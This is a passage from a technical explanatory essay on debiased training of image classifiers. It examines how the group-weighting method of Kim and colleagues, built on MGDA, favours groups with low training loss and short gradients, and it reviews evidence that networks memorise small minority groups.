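| Opposed | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.045 |
| Aligned | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.055 |

In the orthogonal case, MGDA doubles the progress of the group with the short gradient compared with equal weights, and cuts the other group's progress by a factor of 50. In the opposed case, it stops because any step would harm one of the groups. In the aligned case, both groups learn more slowly than with equal weights, even though MGDA gives the short gradient all the weight. A larger weight therefore does not always make a group learn faster, unless one also increases the step size to make up for the shorter combined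 gradient.

At these lengths, the short gradient gets a weight of at least 0.91 at any angle, and a weight of 1 when the angle is below about 84 degrees. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that, for two tasks, MGDA puts all the weight on the shorter gradient if the projection of the longer one onto it is longer than the shorter gradient.

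With more than two groups, MGDA can give no weight to the group with the shortest gradient. Suppose, leaving out GG for simplicity, that the gradients of GC and CG have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and that the gradient of CC has length 0.1 and is orthogonal to both. Weights of one half on GC and one half on CG give a combined gradient of zero, and any weight on CC would make it longer. So although MGDA strongly tends to give more weight to short gradients, it can fail to do so when the groups with longer gradients conflict with each other.

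### How multi-task researchers regard this bias

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on multi-task learning for the claim that MGDA favours tasks with low loss, and they expect this bias to help CC. Multi-task researchers mostly treat the related bias towards short gradients as a defect.

One complaint about MGDA is that it slows training down. The combined gradient can never be longer than the shortest group gradient, because MGDA can always put all the weight on that group. If the network has nearly finished learning one group, its updates therefore become tiny for all of them. MGDA did poorly when Quinton and Rey trained small image networks on 1,024 images and treated the loss on each image as a separate objective. They attribute this to its sensitivity to small gradients. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, a 2021 paper on a rival method, also reports that MGDA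 often learns much more slowly than other methods, and that it can end at any point of the Pareto front, with no control over which.

A more serious problem is that training can stop too early. Le and Ta (2024), in *Toward Finding Strong Pareto Optimal Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two convex objectives in two variables:

$$F_1 = \max(0, |x_1| - 5)^2 + x_2^2, \qquad F_2 = x_1^2 + \max(0, |x_2| - 5)^2.$$

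Both objectives are zero at the origin, which is therefore the best point for both. At the point (5, 0), $F_1$ is already zero and so is its gradient, while $F_2$ is 25. MGDA can put all its weight on $F_1$, get a combined gradient of zero and stop, although moving to the origin would lower $F_2$ to zero without raising $F_1$. In their experiment MGDA got stuck at points of this kind, and a different optimiser did not help.

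The same could happen in debiased training if the network memorised CC first. Once CC's gradient is zero, the parameters are Pareto-stationary by definition, even if the losses of the other three groups are still high. In practice CC's gradient would be small but not exactly zero, so training would slow down rather than stop.

The proposed remedies reduce the influence of short gradients. Le and Ta leave out every objective whose gradient is shorter than a threshold, and prove that this leads to a Pareto-optimal solution for two smooth convex objectives. Quinton and Rey adjust each gradient to remove conflicts and then average the results, so that each objective's influence is proportional to the length of its gradient. Either remedy would work against the aim of Kim and colleagues, who want a small group to keep its influence after the network has fitted it. In multi-task learning there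 is usually no reason to keep working on a task that the network has learned, but in debiased training there may be, because the network may only have memorised the group's examples.

### From low loss to short gradients

MGDA uses only gradients, so adding a constant to a group's loss would not change any weight. The conclusion that MGDA favours groups with low loss therefore depends on a link between the size of a loss and the length of its gradient.

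In multi-task learning, the link between the size of a task's loss and the length of its gradient can come from the scale of the loss function. Different tasks often have different loss functions, and multiplying a task's loss by ten also makes its gradient ten times as long. The groups in debiased training all have the same loss function, so the link has to come from how well the model fits each group.

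The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when the model gives the right label a probability of $p$. A network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has a 1 for the right label and a 0 for every other. With two labels, as in MultiCelebA, both entries have size $1 - p$, which one can call the error:

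| Probability of the right label | Loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

For small losses the two are nearly equal, and the error is never larger than the loss.

To get the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, one multiplies the error by the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The length of that second gradient measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. If it is at most $S$ for every example in group $g$, then

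$$\lVert \nabla L_g(\theta) \rVert \le S\, L_g(\theta).$$

A group that the network fits almost perfectly therefore has a short gradient as well as a low loss, as long as $S$ is not very large. This suggests that MGDA will tend to favour a memorised group.

However, the inequality gives only an upper limit, so groups can rank differently by loss than by gradient length. Gradient length also depends on sensitivity, which can differ between groups, and on how the loss is spread within a group. Suppose two groups both have an average loss of 0.05. In the first, every example has a loss of 0.05 and so an error of about 0.049. In the second, one example in a hundred has a loss of 5 and the rest have none, so the average error is about 0.0099. If sensitivity is the same everywhere and the individual gradients point the same way, the first group's gradient is about five times as long as the second's.

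A group can also have a high loss but a short gradient, because the gradients of its individual examples can cancel out. If a group consists of identical images, half with one label and half with the other, the best a model can do is give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss on every image is then 0.69, but the gradients for the two labels are equal and opposite, so the group's gradient is zero.

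Wrong labels have a similar effect in real data. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a network to recognise two handwritten digits in the same image, and randomly relabelled 80% of the training examples for one of them. The noisy task kept a high loss, but they argue that its gradient was small because noise flattens the loss as a function of the parameters. MGDA at first gave this task a lot of weight and later moved to nearly equal weights. Group DRO also gave the noisy task more weight, because of its high loss. The two methods would weight a memorised group differently, because its loss and gradient are both small.

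### When one model can fit every group

Sener and Koltun used multi-objective optimisation because tasks usually compete, so no single set of parameters is best for all of them. Groups in debiased training, however, share one task, and Kim and colleagues note that one model could in principle fit them all perfectly.

Martinez and colleagues make this more precise for the ideal case of unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. If an example's group gives no information about its label beyond what the input already gives, a single classifier is best for every group, and any positive group weights lead to it.

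This condition holds on MultiCelebA if the photograph shows clearly whether the cheekbones are high. If it does not, the groups compete, because their definition depends on the label. A young woman belongs to GG if her cheekbones are high and to CC if they are low. Suppose a photograph of her gives no clue which they are. Young women make up 73% of GG and 27% of CC, so with equal group weights the formula that Martinez and colleagues derive for the best classifier gives "high" a probability of 73%. The probability is 99.9% with the weights implied by ERM, and 48% if CC has three times the weight of GG. With this ideal classifier, the weights therefore matter only for photographs that leave some doubt about the label.

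Real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit even the doubtful photographs by memorising their labels. As its predicted probabilities approach the correct labels, every error approaches zero, and so do all the group gradients. At a perfect fit, every choice of weights gives a combined gradient of zero, so the point is Pareto-stationary and MGDA's minimisation no longer has a unique solution.

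MGDA's weights depend only on the directions of the gradients and the ratios between their lengths, so they are still well defined when the model is close to a perfect fit. If the orthogonal gradients in the earlier example shrank from 1 and 0.1 to 0.001 and 0.0001, the weights would still be 0.01 and 0.99. Group DRO's weights, by contrast, almost stop changing once the differences in loss are tiny. But the random choice of images in each batch easily distorts small gradients, so MGDA's weights may be unreliable at this stage.

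Every network with zero training loss is a minimax Pareto solution for the training losses and also minimises Group DRO's objective, whether it relies on the bird or on the background. A minimax Pareto solution on the training data therefore does not guarantee good accuracy in the worst group.

A strong ℓ2 penalty can prevent a perfect fit, in which case the groups compete and the weights affect where training ends. Without such a limit, the weights matter only through the path training takes. Different weights can lead a network to different solutions that all fit the training data, and some of these generalise better than others. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on MultiCelebA, MGDA had a higher unbiased accuracy than fixed equal weights. This is some evidence that its path was better, but Pareto theory does not explain why it would be.

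## How the algorithm learns the group weights

Kim and colleagues train the network and the group weights together. They train the network to minimise the weighted average of the group losses, as in the methods above. They update the weights using a separate loss, which combines that average with the squared length that MGDA minimises. The method sorts the examples into groups before training starts, and how it sorts them affects what a low group loss can mean.

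### One mark per bias

For each spurious correlation, or bias, every training example gets a binary mark. The mark is 1 if the example has the attribute value that is most common in its class, and 0 if it has any other value. For an example of class $t$ whose value for attribute $d$ is $b_d$, the rule is

$$g_d = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad b_d = \arg\max_{b}\; \big|\{\text{training examples of class } t \text{ with value } b\}\big|.$$

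Examples with the same list of marks form a group, so $D$ biases give $2^D$ groups. On MultiCelebA, a young woman with high cheekbones has the majority gender and the majority age for her class, so her marks are (1, 1) and she belongs to GG. A young woman with low cheekbones has the marks (0, 0) and belongs to CC.

The marks require a class label and attribute labels for every training example, as does Group DRO. Group DRO normally makes one group for each combination of class and attributes, but one could also group by the attributes alone. The table shows where each scheme puts the 40 young women with low cheekbones.

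| Grouping | Number of groups | Group containing these women | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes only | 4 | Young women | 44,582 | 40 |
| Class and attributes | 8 | Young women with low cheekbones | 0 | 40 |
| One mark per bias | 4 | CC | 110 | 40 |

If the groups depend on attributes alone, a network can predict "high" for every young woman and be wrong about fewer than one in a thousand of them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains why the scheme worked poorly in their tests.

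If each combination of class and attribute forms a group, every group has a single label, and a network can get a low loss on a group by always predicting its label. This is a particular danger for a method that boosts groups with low loss. If the network began to predict "high" more often, the groups with that label would have lower losses and gain weight, which would push the network further towards "high". The binary marks prevent this because 73% of the labels in each of the four groups are "high", so a network that ignores the photograph cannot get any group's loss below about 0.58.

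The shares also mean that gender and age do not predict the label when the four groups have equal weights. In the weighted data, 73% of both women and men have high cheekbones. Unequal weights bring a correlation back. If CC had a weight of 0.4 and the other groups 0.2 each, 65% of women and 80% of men would have high cheekbones, the reverse of the original bias.

Merging the classes also makes the groups fewer and larger. The smallest group in MultiCelebA has 150 images instead of 40. Waterbirds has two groups instead of four, and Multi-Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, has four instead of 40.

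The rule fits less well when both classes have the same majority attribute. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the non-blond people include 71,629 women and 66,874 men, so women are the majority for both hair colours. Taken literally, the rule would divide the data into women and men, and blond men would make up only 2% of the men's group. By the definition that led Kim and colleagues to reject CivilComments, hair colour and gender would not have a spurious correlation.

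### One loss for the network and another for the weights

Group weights have to be positive and add up to one. To guarantee this, the algorithm keeps a raw score $\alpha_g$ for each group and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_g = \frac{e^{\alpha_g}}{\sum_h e^{\alpha_h}}.$$

The scores start out equal, so the weights do too. A softmax weight can become very small but never zero, so every group keeps some influence, whereas MGDA can drop a group entirely.

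The network's parameters $\theta$ minimise the usual weighted objective, $L_{\text{model}} = \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$. The scores minimise a different loss:

$$L_{\text{weights}} = \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) + \lambda \,\Big\lVert \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta) \Big\rVert^2.$$

The sum of group losses can be called the loss term, and the rest the gradient term. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gradient term and changes during training. The algorithm treats the group gradients as fixed here, so it can lower the gradient term only by changing the weights.

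Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group-balanced batch, and take a gradient descent step on the network's parameters to lower $L_{\text{model}}$, keeping the weights fixed.
2. After $U$ such steps, compute each group's gradient separately and take one gradient descent step on the scores to lower $L_{\text{weights}}$.
3. At the same time, take one gradient ascent step on $\lambda$, which raises $L_{\text{weights}}$.

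On MultiCelebA, the step size is 0.0002 for the network and 0.01 for both the scores and the multiplier. The update period $U$ is 10, but Kim and colleagues found that changing the period made little difference on this dataset. Across datasets, the period ranges from 1 on CelebA to 50 on Multi-Color MNIST.

Unlike MGDA, this algorithm only nudges the weights, so they change gradually and one unusual batch has little effect.

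The scheme comes from machine translation. Li and Gong (2021), in *Robust Optimization for Multilingual Translation with Imbalanced Data*, trained one network to translate many languages, a few of which had most of the training data. They gave each language's loss a weight and learned the weights by alternating descent and ascent in the same way, aiming to steer training towards flat regions of the loss. Their objective also contains the weighted losses and the squared length of the combined gradient. Kim and colleagues used the softmax instead of penalties to keep the weights valid, and applied the scheme to groups that share one task.

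### What the loss term does

Raising one group's score raises its weight and lowers all the others. The derivative of $w_k$ with respect to its own score is $w_k(1 - w_k)$, and the derivative of any other weight $w_g$ with respect to $\alpha_k$ is $-w_g w_k$. Writing $\bar L = \sum_g w_g L_g$ for the weighted average loss, the slope of the loss term is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_k} \sum_g w_g L_g = w_k L_k - w_k \sum_g w_g L_g = w_k\,(L_k - \bar L).$$

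Gradient descent moves each score against its slope, so a group's score rises if its loss is below the average and falls if its loss is above it. Here is an example of one step from equal weights. The training losses are invented and average 0.15, and the step size is 1 to make the changes visible.

| Group | Training loss | Loss minus average | Slope | Change in score | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
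| GG | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.0125 | +0.0125 | 0.253 |
| GC | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.0125 | −0.0125 | 0.247 |
| CG | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.0250 | −0.0250 | 0.244 |
| CC | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.0250 | +0.0250 | 0.256 |

CC gains the most weight, but GG also gains some. Both shortcuts work on every image in GG, so its loss can be low without memorisation. The loss term has the same effect whether a group's loss is low for this reason or because the model has memorised the group. If GG had the lowest loss, it would gain the most weight, and the group weights would move back towards those of ERM.

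GG's gain may not last, because the weighted average moves towards CC's loss as CC gains weight. If CC had a weight of 0.7 and the other groups 0.1 each, the average would be 0.09, below GG's loss of 0.10.

At equal weights, the loss term's step is the opposite of a Group DRO update and, with four groups and the same step size, a quarter as large. Group DRO multiplies the ratio of two groups' weights by $e^{\eta(L_g - L_h)}$, while the loss term multiplies it by $e^{-\eta(L_g - L_h)/4}$. Extra weight tends to lower a group's loss, which slows the group's further gains in weight in Group DRO but can bring it still more weight under the loss term. The slope includes the factor $w_k$, so the score of a group with very little weight hardly changes and the group regains weight slowly.

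With the step size of 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used on MultiCelebA, one update with the losses in the table would raise CC's weight only from 0.25 to 0.25006. After 150 updates, which take 1,500 training steps, it would be about 0.26 if the losses stayed the same. A large shift in the weights would therefore have to come from much bigger differences in loss or from the gradient term.

The 2023 workshop version of the method has the same loss term, but there Kim and colleagues described its effect as a fault. They found that learning the weights from the loss term alone gave worse results than keeping them equal. They attributed this to the term raising the weight of groups with small training losses and lowering the weight of groups that the model has difficulty learning, which "runs counter to the goal of debiased training". In 2024, they again found that the loss term alone did worse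 than equal weights, but they presented its effect as helping the worst group, CC, because CC has the lowest training loss.

### How the gradient term gains influence

Let $v = \sum_g w_g \nabla L_g$ be the combined gradient. The same calculation as before gives the slope of the gradient term:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_k}\, \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 = 2\lambda\, w_k \left( v \cdot \nabla L_k - \lVert v \rVert^2 \right).$$

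A small training step lowers the loss of group $k$ at a rate of $v \cdot \nabla L_k$, and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is the weighted average of these rates. The gradient term therefore raises the score of any group whose loss is falling more slowly than average, or is rising. This often includes groups with gradients of small norm, so the term brings MGDA's tendency to favour them into the method.

The two terms agree about a memorised group that has a low loss and a short gradient. They can disagree about a group that the network has yet to learn. Suppose that CG's loss is 0.10 above the average, as in the table, and that the current training steps are making it worse, with $v \cdot \nabla L_{CG} = -0.1$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 0.4$. The slope of CG's score is then

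$$w_{CG}\left(0.10 + 2\lambda(-0.1 - 0.4)\right) = w_{CG}\,(0.10 - \lambda).$$

CG's score falls while $\lambda$ is below 0.10 and rises once $\lambda$ is above it.

The multiplier starts at zero, so the loss term alone determines the first change to the weights. After that, $\lambda$ grows by gradient ascent. The derivative of $L_{\text{weights}}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the squared length of the combined gradient, so each update is

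$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_2 \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta_2$ is the step size for the scores and the multiplier. If the squared length stayed at 0.4 and $\eta_2$ were 0.01, $\lambda$ would grow by 0.004 per update and reach 0.10 after 25 updates, or 250 training steps with $U = 10$. For all that time, the algorithm would lower CG's score even though training was making CG worse.

The multiplier can never fall, because a squared length cannot be negative. Li and Gong instead require only that the squared length be no greater than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Their multiplier changes in proportion to $\lVert v \rVert^2 - \epsilon$, so it falls once the combined gradient is short enough. Without a tolerance, the multiplier would stop growing only if the combined gradient were exactly zero. In practice, it would keep growing even at a Pareto-stationary point, because the algorithm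 estimates the gradients from small batches, and random differences between batches keep the estimated length above zero.

A larger multiplier does not guarantee that the gradient term dominates, because gradients usually shrink during training. When losses are small, a group's loss and the length of its gradient are both roughly proportional to the network's errors. If every error became ten times smaller, the differences in loss would shrink about tenfold, but the products of gradients in the gradient term would shrink about a hundredfold. The multiplier would then have to be about ten times larger to keep the same balance between the two terms. The gradient term is therefore most likely to dominate while the network still makes sizeable errors, and the loss term could become stronger again close to a perfect fit.

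On MultiCelebA, the weight of CC rises during training and the weights of the other three groups fall. Kim and colleagues think the network first learns features from all the groups and later concentrates on the smallest one. GG's weight falls here, although it rises in the worked step. Either GG's loss was not far enough below the average, or the gradient term outweighed the effect of its low loss.

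### The cost of separate gradients

An ordinary training step takes one backward pass through the network, but an update of the weights takes one for every group. Kim and colleagues give the cost of one pass through the data with $D$ biases as

$$a + b + c + \frac{2^D b + d + e}{U},$$

where $a$ is the cost of the forward passes, $b$ the backward passes, $c$ the updates to the network, and $d$ and $e$ the updates to the scores and the multiplier. With $U = 10$, the separate gradients add the equivalent of 0.4 backward passes per training step for four groups, and 1.6 for sixteen.

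Kim and colleagues also timed the method on MultiCelebA with two, three and four biases. One pass through the data took 67 seconds with four groups, 82 with eight and 113 with sixteen. These times are very close to a fixed 52 seconds plus 3.75 seconds per group, which suggests that the separate gradients account for about 15 of the 67 seconds in the four-group case. That share is modest, though much larger than the share of extra time Group DRO adds.

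Kim and colleagues point out that the total computing time grows more slowly than the number of groups. However, the number of groups doubles with every added bias. At 3.75 seconds per group, ten biases would mean 1,024 groups and more than an hour per pass. Lack of data would become a problem before computing time did, because a batch of 512 images could not include every group, and the paper notes that some groups are often empty when there are many biases.

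### Does the method find the minimax Pareto solution?

Kim and colleagues write that their algorithm steers training towards the minimax Pareto solution, the one whose highest group loss is lowest. Their informal argument is that CC has the worst test accuracy and both terms raise its weight, so the method should improve the worst result.

On the training losses, the loss term pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose that the network is fixed and only the weights can change. A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so the loss term is lowest when all the weight is on the group with the lowest loss:

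$$\min_w \sum_g w_g L_g = \min_g L_g.$$

In the worked step, the loss term favours CC, whose loss is 0.05. Group DRO maximises the same sum over the weights, so it favours CG, whose loss is 0.25. If the loss term were minimised over the network as well as the weights, a network that fitted a single group perfectly would be optimal. For example, it could memorise the 150 faces in CC and be wrong about everyone else.

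The same preference appears in comparisons between trained models. In the earlier example of three models, B was the minimax choice, but if the weights are free to change, the loss term favours A because its lowest group loss is 0.05, compared with 0.20 for B.

The gradient term does not correct this, because it depends only on gradients and not on which loss is highest. The theory behind the term concerns Pareto-stationary points in general, and in the workshop version Kim and colleagues claimed only that their method leads to such a point.

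The claim can therefore hold only for test losses, and it depends on the empirical premise that the group with the lowest training loss also has the highest test loss. Kim and colleagues argue that overfitting makes this true of CC. In the worked step, CG's training loss is 0.20 higher than CC's, so CC has the higher test loss only if its generalisation gap is more than 0.20 larger than CG's. Low training loss does not generally mean poor test results. GG has the second-lowest training loss in the example, yet a model that relies on the shortcuts does best on this group.

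Even if CC is the worst group on new data at first, it may not remain so as it improves, and a minimax method would then have to shift weight to another group. The updates here use only training data, so CC can keep gaining weight as long as its training loss stays low and its gradient small. In group DRO, by contrast, the weights stop changing when the training losses are equal.

In the MultiCelebA experiments, Kim and colleagues get information about new data from the validation set and use it to decide when to stop training. This lets them stop before a growing weight on CC harms the other groups too much.

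## When low training loss marks a small, overfitted group

Kim and colleagues take a low training loss as a sign that the network has memorised a group and will do badly on new examples from it. This inference rests on three premises:

- Networks memorise small groups.
- Memorisation gives these groups the lowest training loss.
- No other group has an equally low loss for a different reason.

Good evidence shows that networks memorise small groups. Whether a memorised group has the lowest training loss depends on how often training repeats its examples, and whether another group also has a low loss depends on the dataset.

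### Evidence that networks memorise small groups

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, explain memorisation with a simple artificial dataset. Each input has a core feature that depends only on the label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with the label in the training data, and many example-specific features of random noise. The noise is unrelated to the label, but a model can use it to recognise individual training examples. In their simulation, they made the spurious feature agree with the label in 90% of the training examples and made it five times larger so that the model would learn it sooner than the core feature.

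Without noise, the model first learned the spurious feature, which fitted the majority. It could then fit the exceptions only by using the core feature, so it did well on new examples of every kind. With noise, it fitted each exception by using that example's individual noise. Its training loss fell to zero, so nothing was left to push it towards the core feature.

Bayat and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained with ERM on very large datasets. The model classifies every training example correctly with or without noise features. With enough of them, however, its predictions on new examples follow the spurious attribute, and its test accuracy is 50% because that attribute is unrelated to the label in the test data.

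They also measured memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. Their measure, self-influence, is the probability the network gives to an example's correct label when trained with that example, minus the probability when trained without it. They approximated this, since retraining the network once for every example would take too long. The minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, had higher self-influence than the majority groups. The network's success on minority-group images therefore depended more on having trained on those same images.

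Two studies from 2025 looked for memorisation in particular parts of a network. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. They then set to zero a few of its channels, the feature detectors in each layer, which the paper calls neurons. The table shows the effect of removing the channels with the largest weights. Accuracies are in per cent, and changes are in percentage points.

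| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Change in training accuracy, one channel | Change in training accuracy, three channels | Change in test accuracy, three channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

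Choosing channels by gradient size gave a similar contrast. The largest change was 12.0 points in the minority groups and 2.2 in the majority groups. On CelebA, removing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for blond men and by at most 4.9 points for any other group.

Removing three channels hardly affected the test results for waterbirds on land, so these channels seem to have helped the network with particular training images and not with the group in general. Another possible explanation is that any disturbance could flip the network's answers on minority images, because it gets many of them wrong even before the change and is probably unsure about many of the others. But the network should be at least as unsure about new images from this group, so the test results are evidence against this explanation.

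The evidence is still limited, because the training data has only 56 waterbirds on land and the change of 10.7 points amounts to six images. The results for landbirds on water are also erratic. Training accuracy changed by 4.9 points with one channel removed, 1.6 with three and 20.7 with five. With three removed, test accuracy changed more than training accuracy.

You et al. then fine-tuned the network to produce similar features with and without its most critical channels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. They attribute the gain to less memorisation, but the fine-tuning also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. With cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy reached only 71.3%.

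In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) took CelebA images of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. For each image, they removed channels one at a time until the network changed its prediction, choosing channels so as to disturb the predictions on other images as little as possible. Images of blond men required considerably fewer removals. In about three-quarters of cases, removing the channels tied to one blond man also improved the test accuracy of the worst group, which suggests that memorising these images was harmful.

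Nanfack and Belilovsky's method, FairDropout, tries to confine memorisation to known neurons. It adds a layer in which some neurons are available to every training example, while each example can use only a random selection of the rest. The network is meant to memorise an example through the neurons reserved for it, so all the reserved neurons can be switched off after training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with these neurons on and about 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so a better training run cannot explain the difference. On three other datasets, where Nanfack and Belilovsky chose the settings without group labels, FairDropout beat ERM by 2 to 4 points.

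All these studies used ERM on data with one spurious correlation, and their smallest groups ranged from 56 to 1,387 examples. CC has 150 examples, which is within that range. Group-balanced sampling should make memorisation even more likely.

### When memorisation gives small groups the lowest loss

Memorising a group does not by itself make its training loss lower than that of other groups. In the network that You and colleagues studied, the minority groups had higher training loss than the majority groups. Their discussion describes both kinds of group as having high training accuracy, but in their baseline it was 48% for landbirds on water, 70% for the other minority group and about 97% for the majority groups. With two labels, every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average training loss for landbirds on water was at least 0.36. They kept the version of the network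 with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which probably came from before the network had fitted the minority examples.

Kim and colleagues found the same order on MultiCelebA, where the small groups had higher training and test losses than the large ones under ERM. They acknowledge that giving more weight to groups with high training loss, as the usual rule does, can help in this situation.

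When they trained on the average of the four group losses, the generalisation gap now depended on group size, with wider gaps for smaller groups, which they attribute to memorisation. They also state that CC had the lowest training loss of the four groups. A wider gap alone would not prove this, since it could equally come from a higher test loss.

The weights in their Group DRO experiment support this indirectly. Group DRO lowered the weights of both halves of CC, the images with high cheekbones and those with low ones, so both halves must have had losses below roughly the weighted average for much of training, though not necessarily the lowest losses.

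Repetition can explain why the order reverses. Suppose training lasts 1,500 steps, with the same batches of 512 images as before. The network then processes 768,000 images. Random batches draw these evenly from the whole training set, while group-balanced batches draw 192,000 from each group.

| Group | Images | Times the network sees each image, random batches | Times the network sees each image, balanced batches |
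| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GG | 60,802 | 11 | 3 |
| GC | 3,000 | 11 | 64 |
| CG | 3,000 | 11 | 64 |
| CC | 150 | 11 | 1,280 |

With random batches, each CC image appears no more often than any other image, so the loss on CC images stays high until the network fits these exceptions. With balanced batches, the network has far more opportunity to memorise CC images than any others.

This happens early in training. After 100 balanced steps, the network has trained on each CC image about 85 times but on at most a fifth of the images in GG. This fits with Kim and colleagues' observation that, under Group DRO, the small groups already had lower training losses in the early stages.

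One can make the argument more precise with a linear model like the one that Bayat and colleagues analyse. Let $c_j$ be the weight of training example $j$ in the objective, $r_j$ its error (one minus the probability of the right label), and $\epsilon_j$ its vector of noise features. With many noise features, the vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so what the model learns from one example's noise hardly affects the others. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the usual logistic loss then raises the score for the example's right label, through the noise alone, by about

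$$\eta\, c_j\, r_j\, \lVert \epsilon_j \rVert^2.$$

The speed of memorisation is therefore proportional to the example's weight. With equal group weights, a CC image has about 112 times the weight it has under ERM, and about 405 times the weight of a GG image. For the same error and amount of noise, the model memorises the CC image faster by the same factors, whether the extra weight comes from sampling the image more often or from multiplying its loss.

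The model learns the core feature from all the examples together, and the feature helps with all of them. When the four groups have equal weights, the shortcuts no longer help overall, so the loss on GG depends mainly on how well the model has learned the core feature. CC benefits from both the core feature and memorisation, so its training loss is lower. The memorised noise doesn't help on new images, so CC has a wider generalisation gap. The same difference in weights applies to a deep network, although it is not linear.

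The inference also requires the low-loss group to do badly on new examples, and the evidence for this from MultiCelebA is weak. When Kim and colleagues kept the four weights equal throughout training, test accuracy was 78.4% on CC and between 79.0% and 80.0% on the other groups. CC was the worst group by only 0.6 points, which is less than the standard deviations across three runs (1.3 to 2.9 points), so memorisation had not made the model clearly less accurate on CC than on the other groups. Early stopping may have ended training before overfitting did much harm to CC, and groups with similar accuracy can still differ in loss.

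### Other groups with a low training loss

A network can have a low training loss on a group because it has memorised the group or because the group is easy. The table compares these two cases with two that have a high training loss. The losses are invented. The last two columns show how two simple rules would change each group's weight.

| Group | Training loss | Test loss | Generalisation gap | Rule that boosts low loss | Rule that boosts high loss |
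| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small and memorised | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.15 | Raises | Lowers |
| Large and easy | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Raises | Lowers |
| Noisy labels, not memorised | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Lowers | Raises |
| Small and not yet fitted | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.15 | Lowers | Raises |

Each rule makes sense for some of these groups and not for others. Boosting high loss is right for a small group that the network has not yet fitted, but it neglects a memorised group and wastes weight on one with noisy labels. Boosting low loss avoids the noisy group and keeps attention on the memorised one, but it also rewards the easy group and takes weight from the group that the network has yet to learn. (Whether a memorised group actually benefits from more weight is a separate question.)

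The memorised group and the easy group both have a training loss of 0.05, but the generalisation gap distinguishes them, at 1.15 for the memorised group and 0.03 for the easy one. Bayat and colleagues likewise write that memorisation can completely hide a network's failure to learn the real pattern, and that the failure shows only on held-out data.

On MultiCelebA, the most likely easy group is GG. Its test accuracy is 98.2% with ERM but falls to 79.6% when the groups have equal weights, because the shortcuts then no longer help. A network that gets a fifth of new GG images wrong, and has seen each training image only a few times, probably does not have a very low training loss on GG. The premise that no other group has a loss as low as the small, overfitted group's is therefore plausible here, as long as the weights stay close to equal.

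The idea that low training loss marks a small, overfitted group is less plausible on the coloured digits of Multi-Color MNIST. When Kim and colleagues gave the groups equal influence by upweighting, test accuracy was 100.0% on GG and only 37.1% on CC. A group with perfect test accuracy almost certainly has a very low training loss too. On this dataset, it would therefore be hard to distinguish the group that most needs help from the one that least needs it by training loss alone.

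Noisy labels are a further complication, because a network can memorise them too. The group then moves from the third row of the table to something like the first, with a low training loss and a high test loss. But a wide gap no longer means that the network has failed to learn the real pattern. Suppose that 20% of a group's labels are wrong, in both the training and the test data. A network learns the correct rule perfectly, gives a probability of 99% to the label that the rule indicates for each new image, and memorises the wrong labels in the training data. Its training loss is about 0.01, while its test loss is

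$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 4.61 \approx 0.93.$$

The gap is 0.92, although the network has nothing left to learn about this group.

Bayat and colleagues show the difference in a regression task with noisy targets. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true function and used those features only to fit the noise, so it still predicted well on new inputs. When the features were ten times stronger, the model relied on them so much that it learned the function only partly. In both cases, the model was trained until its training loss was below 10⁻⁶, so training loss could not distinguish the two kinds of memorisation.

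Some groups also have labels that are harder to predict even though nobody has made a mistake. For example, a beard or a turned head can hide a person's cheekbones, and such photographs may be more common in one group than in another. If the photograph determines the label with a probability of only $q$, no model can have an expected test loss below

$$-q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q),$$

which is 0.33 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.50 for $q = 0.8$. Until the network memorises such a group, its training loss stays high, and a rule that boosts high loss will keep giving it weight to no effect. Once the network has memorised the group, the training loss is low and the gap is wide, just as for a small group that the network could still learn to recognise properly. To tell these apart, one would need an estimate of the lowest loss that is possible for each group, which is the idea behind weighting by excess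 loss.

### Why other methods treat low loss as a sign of bias

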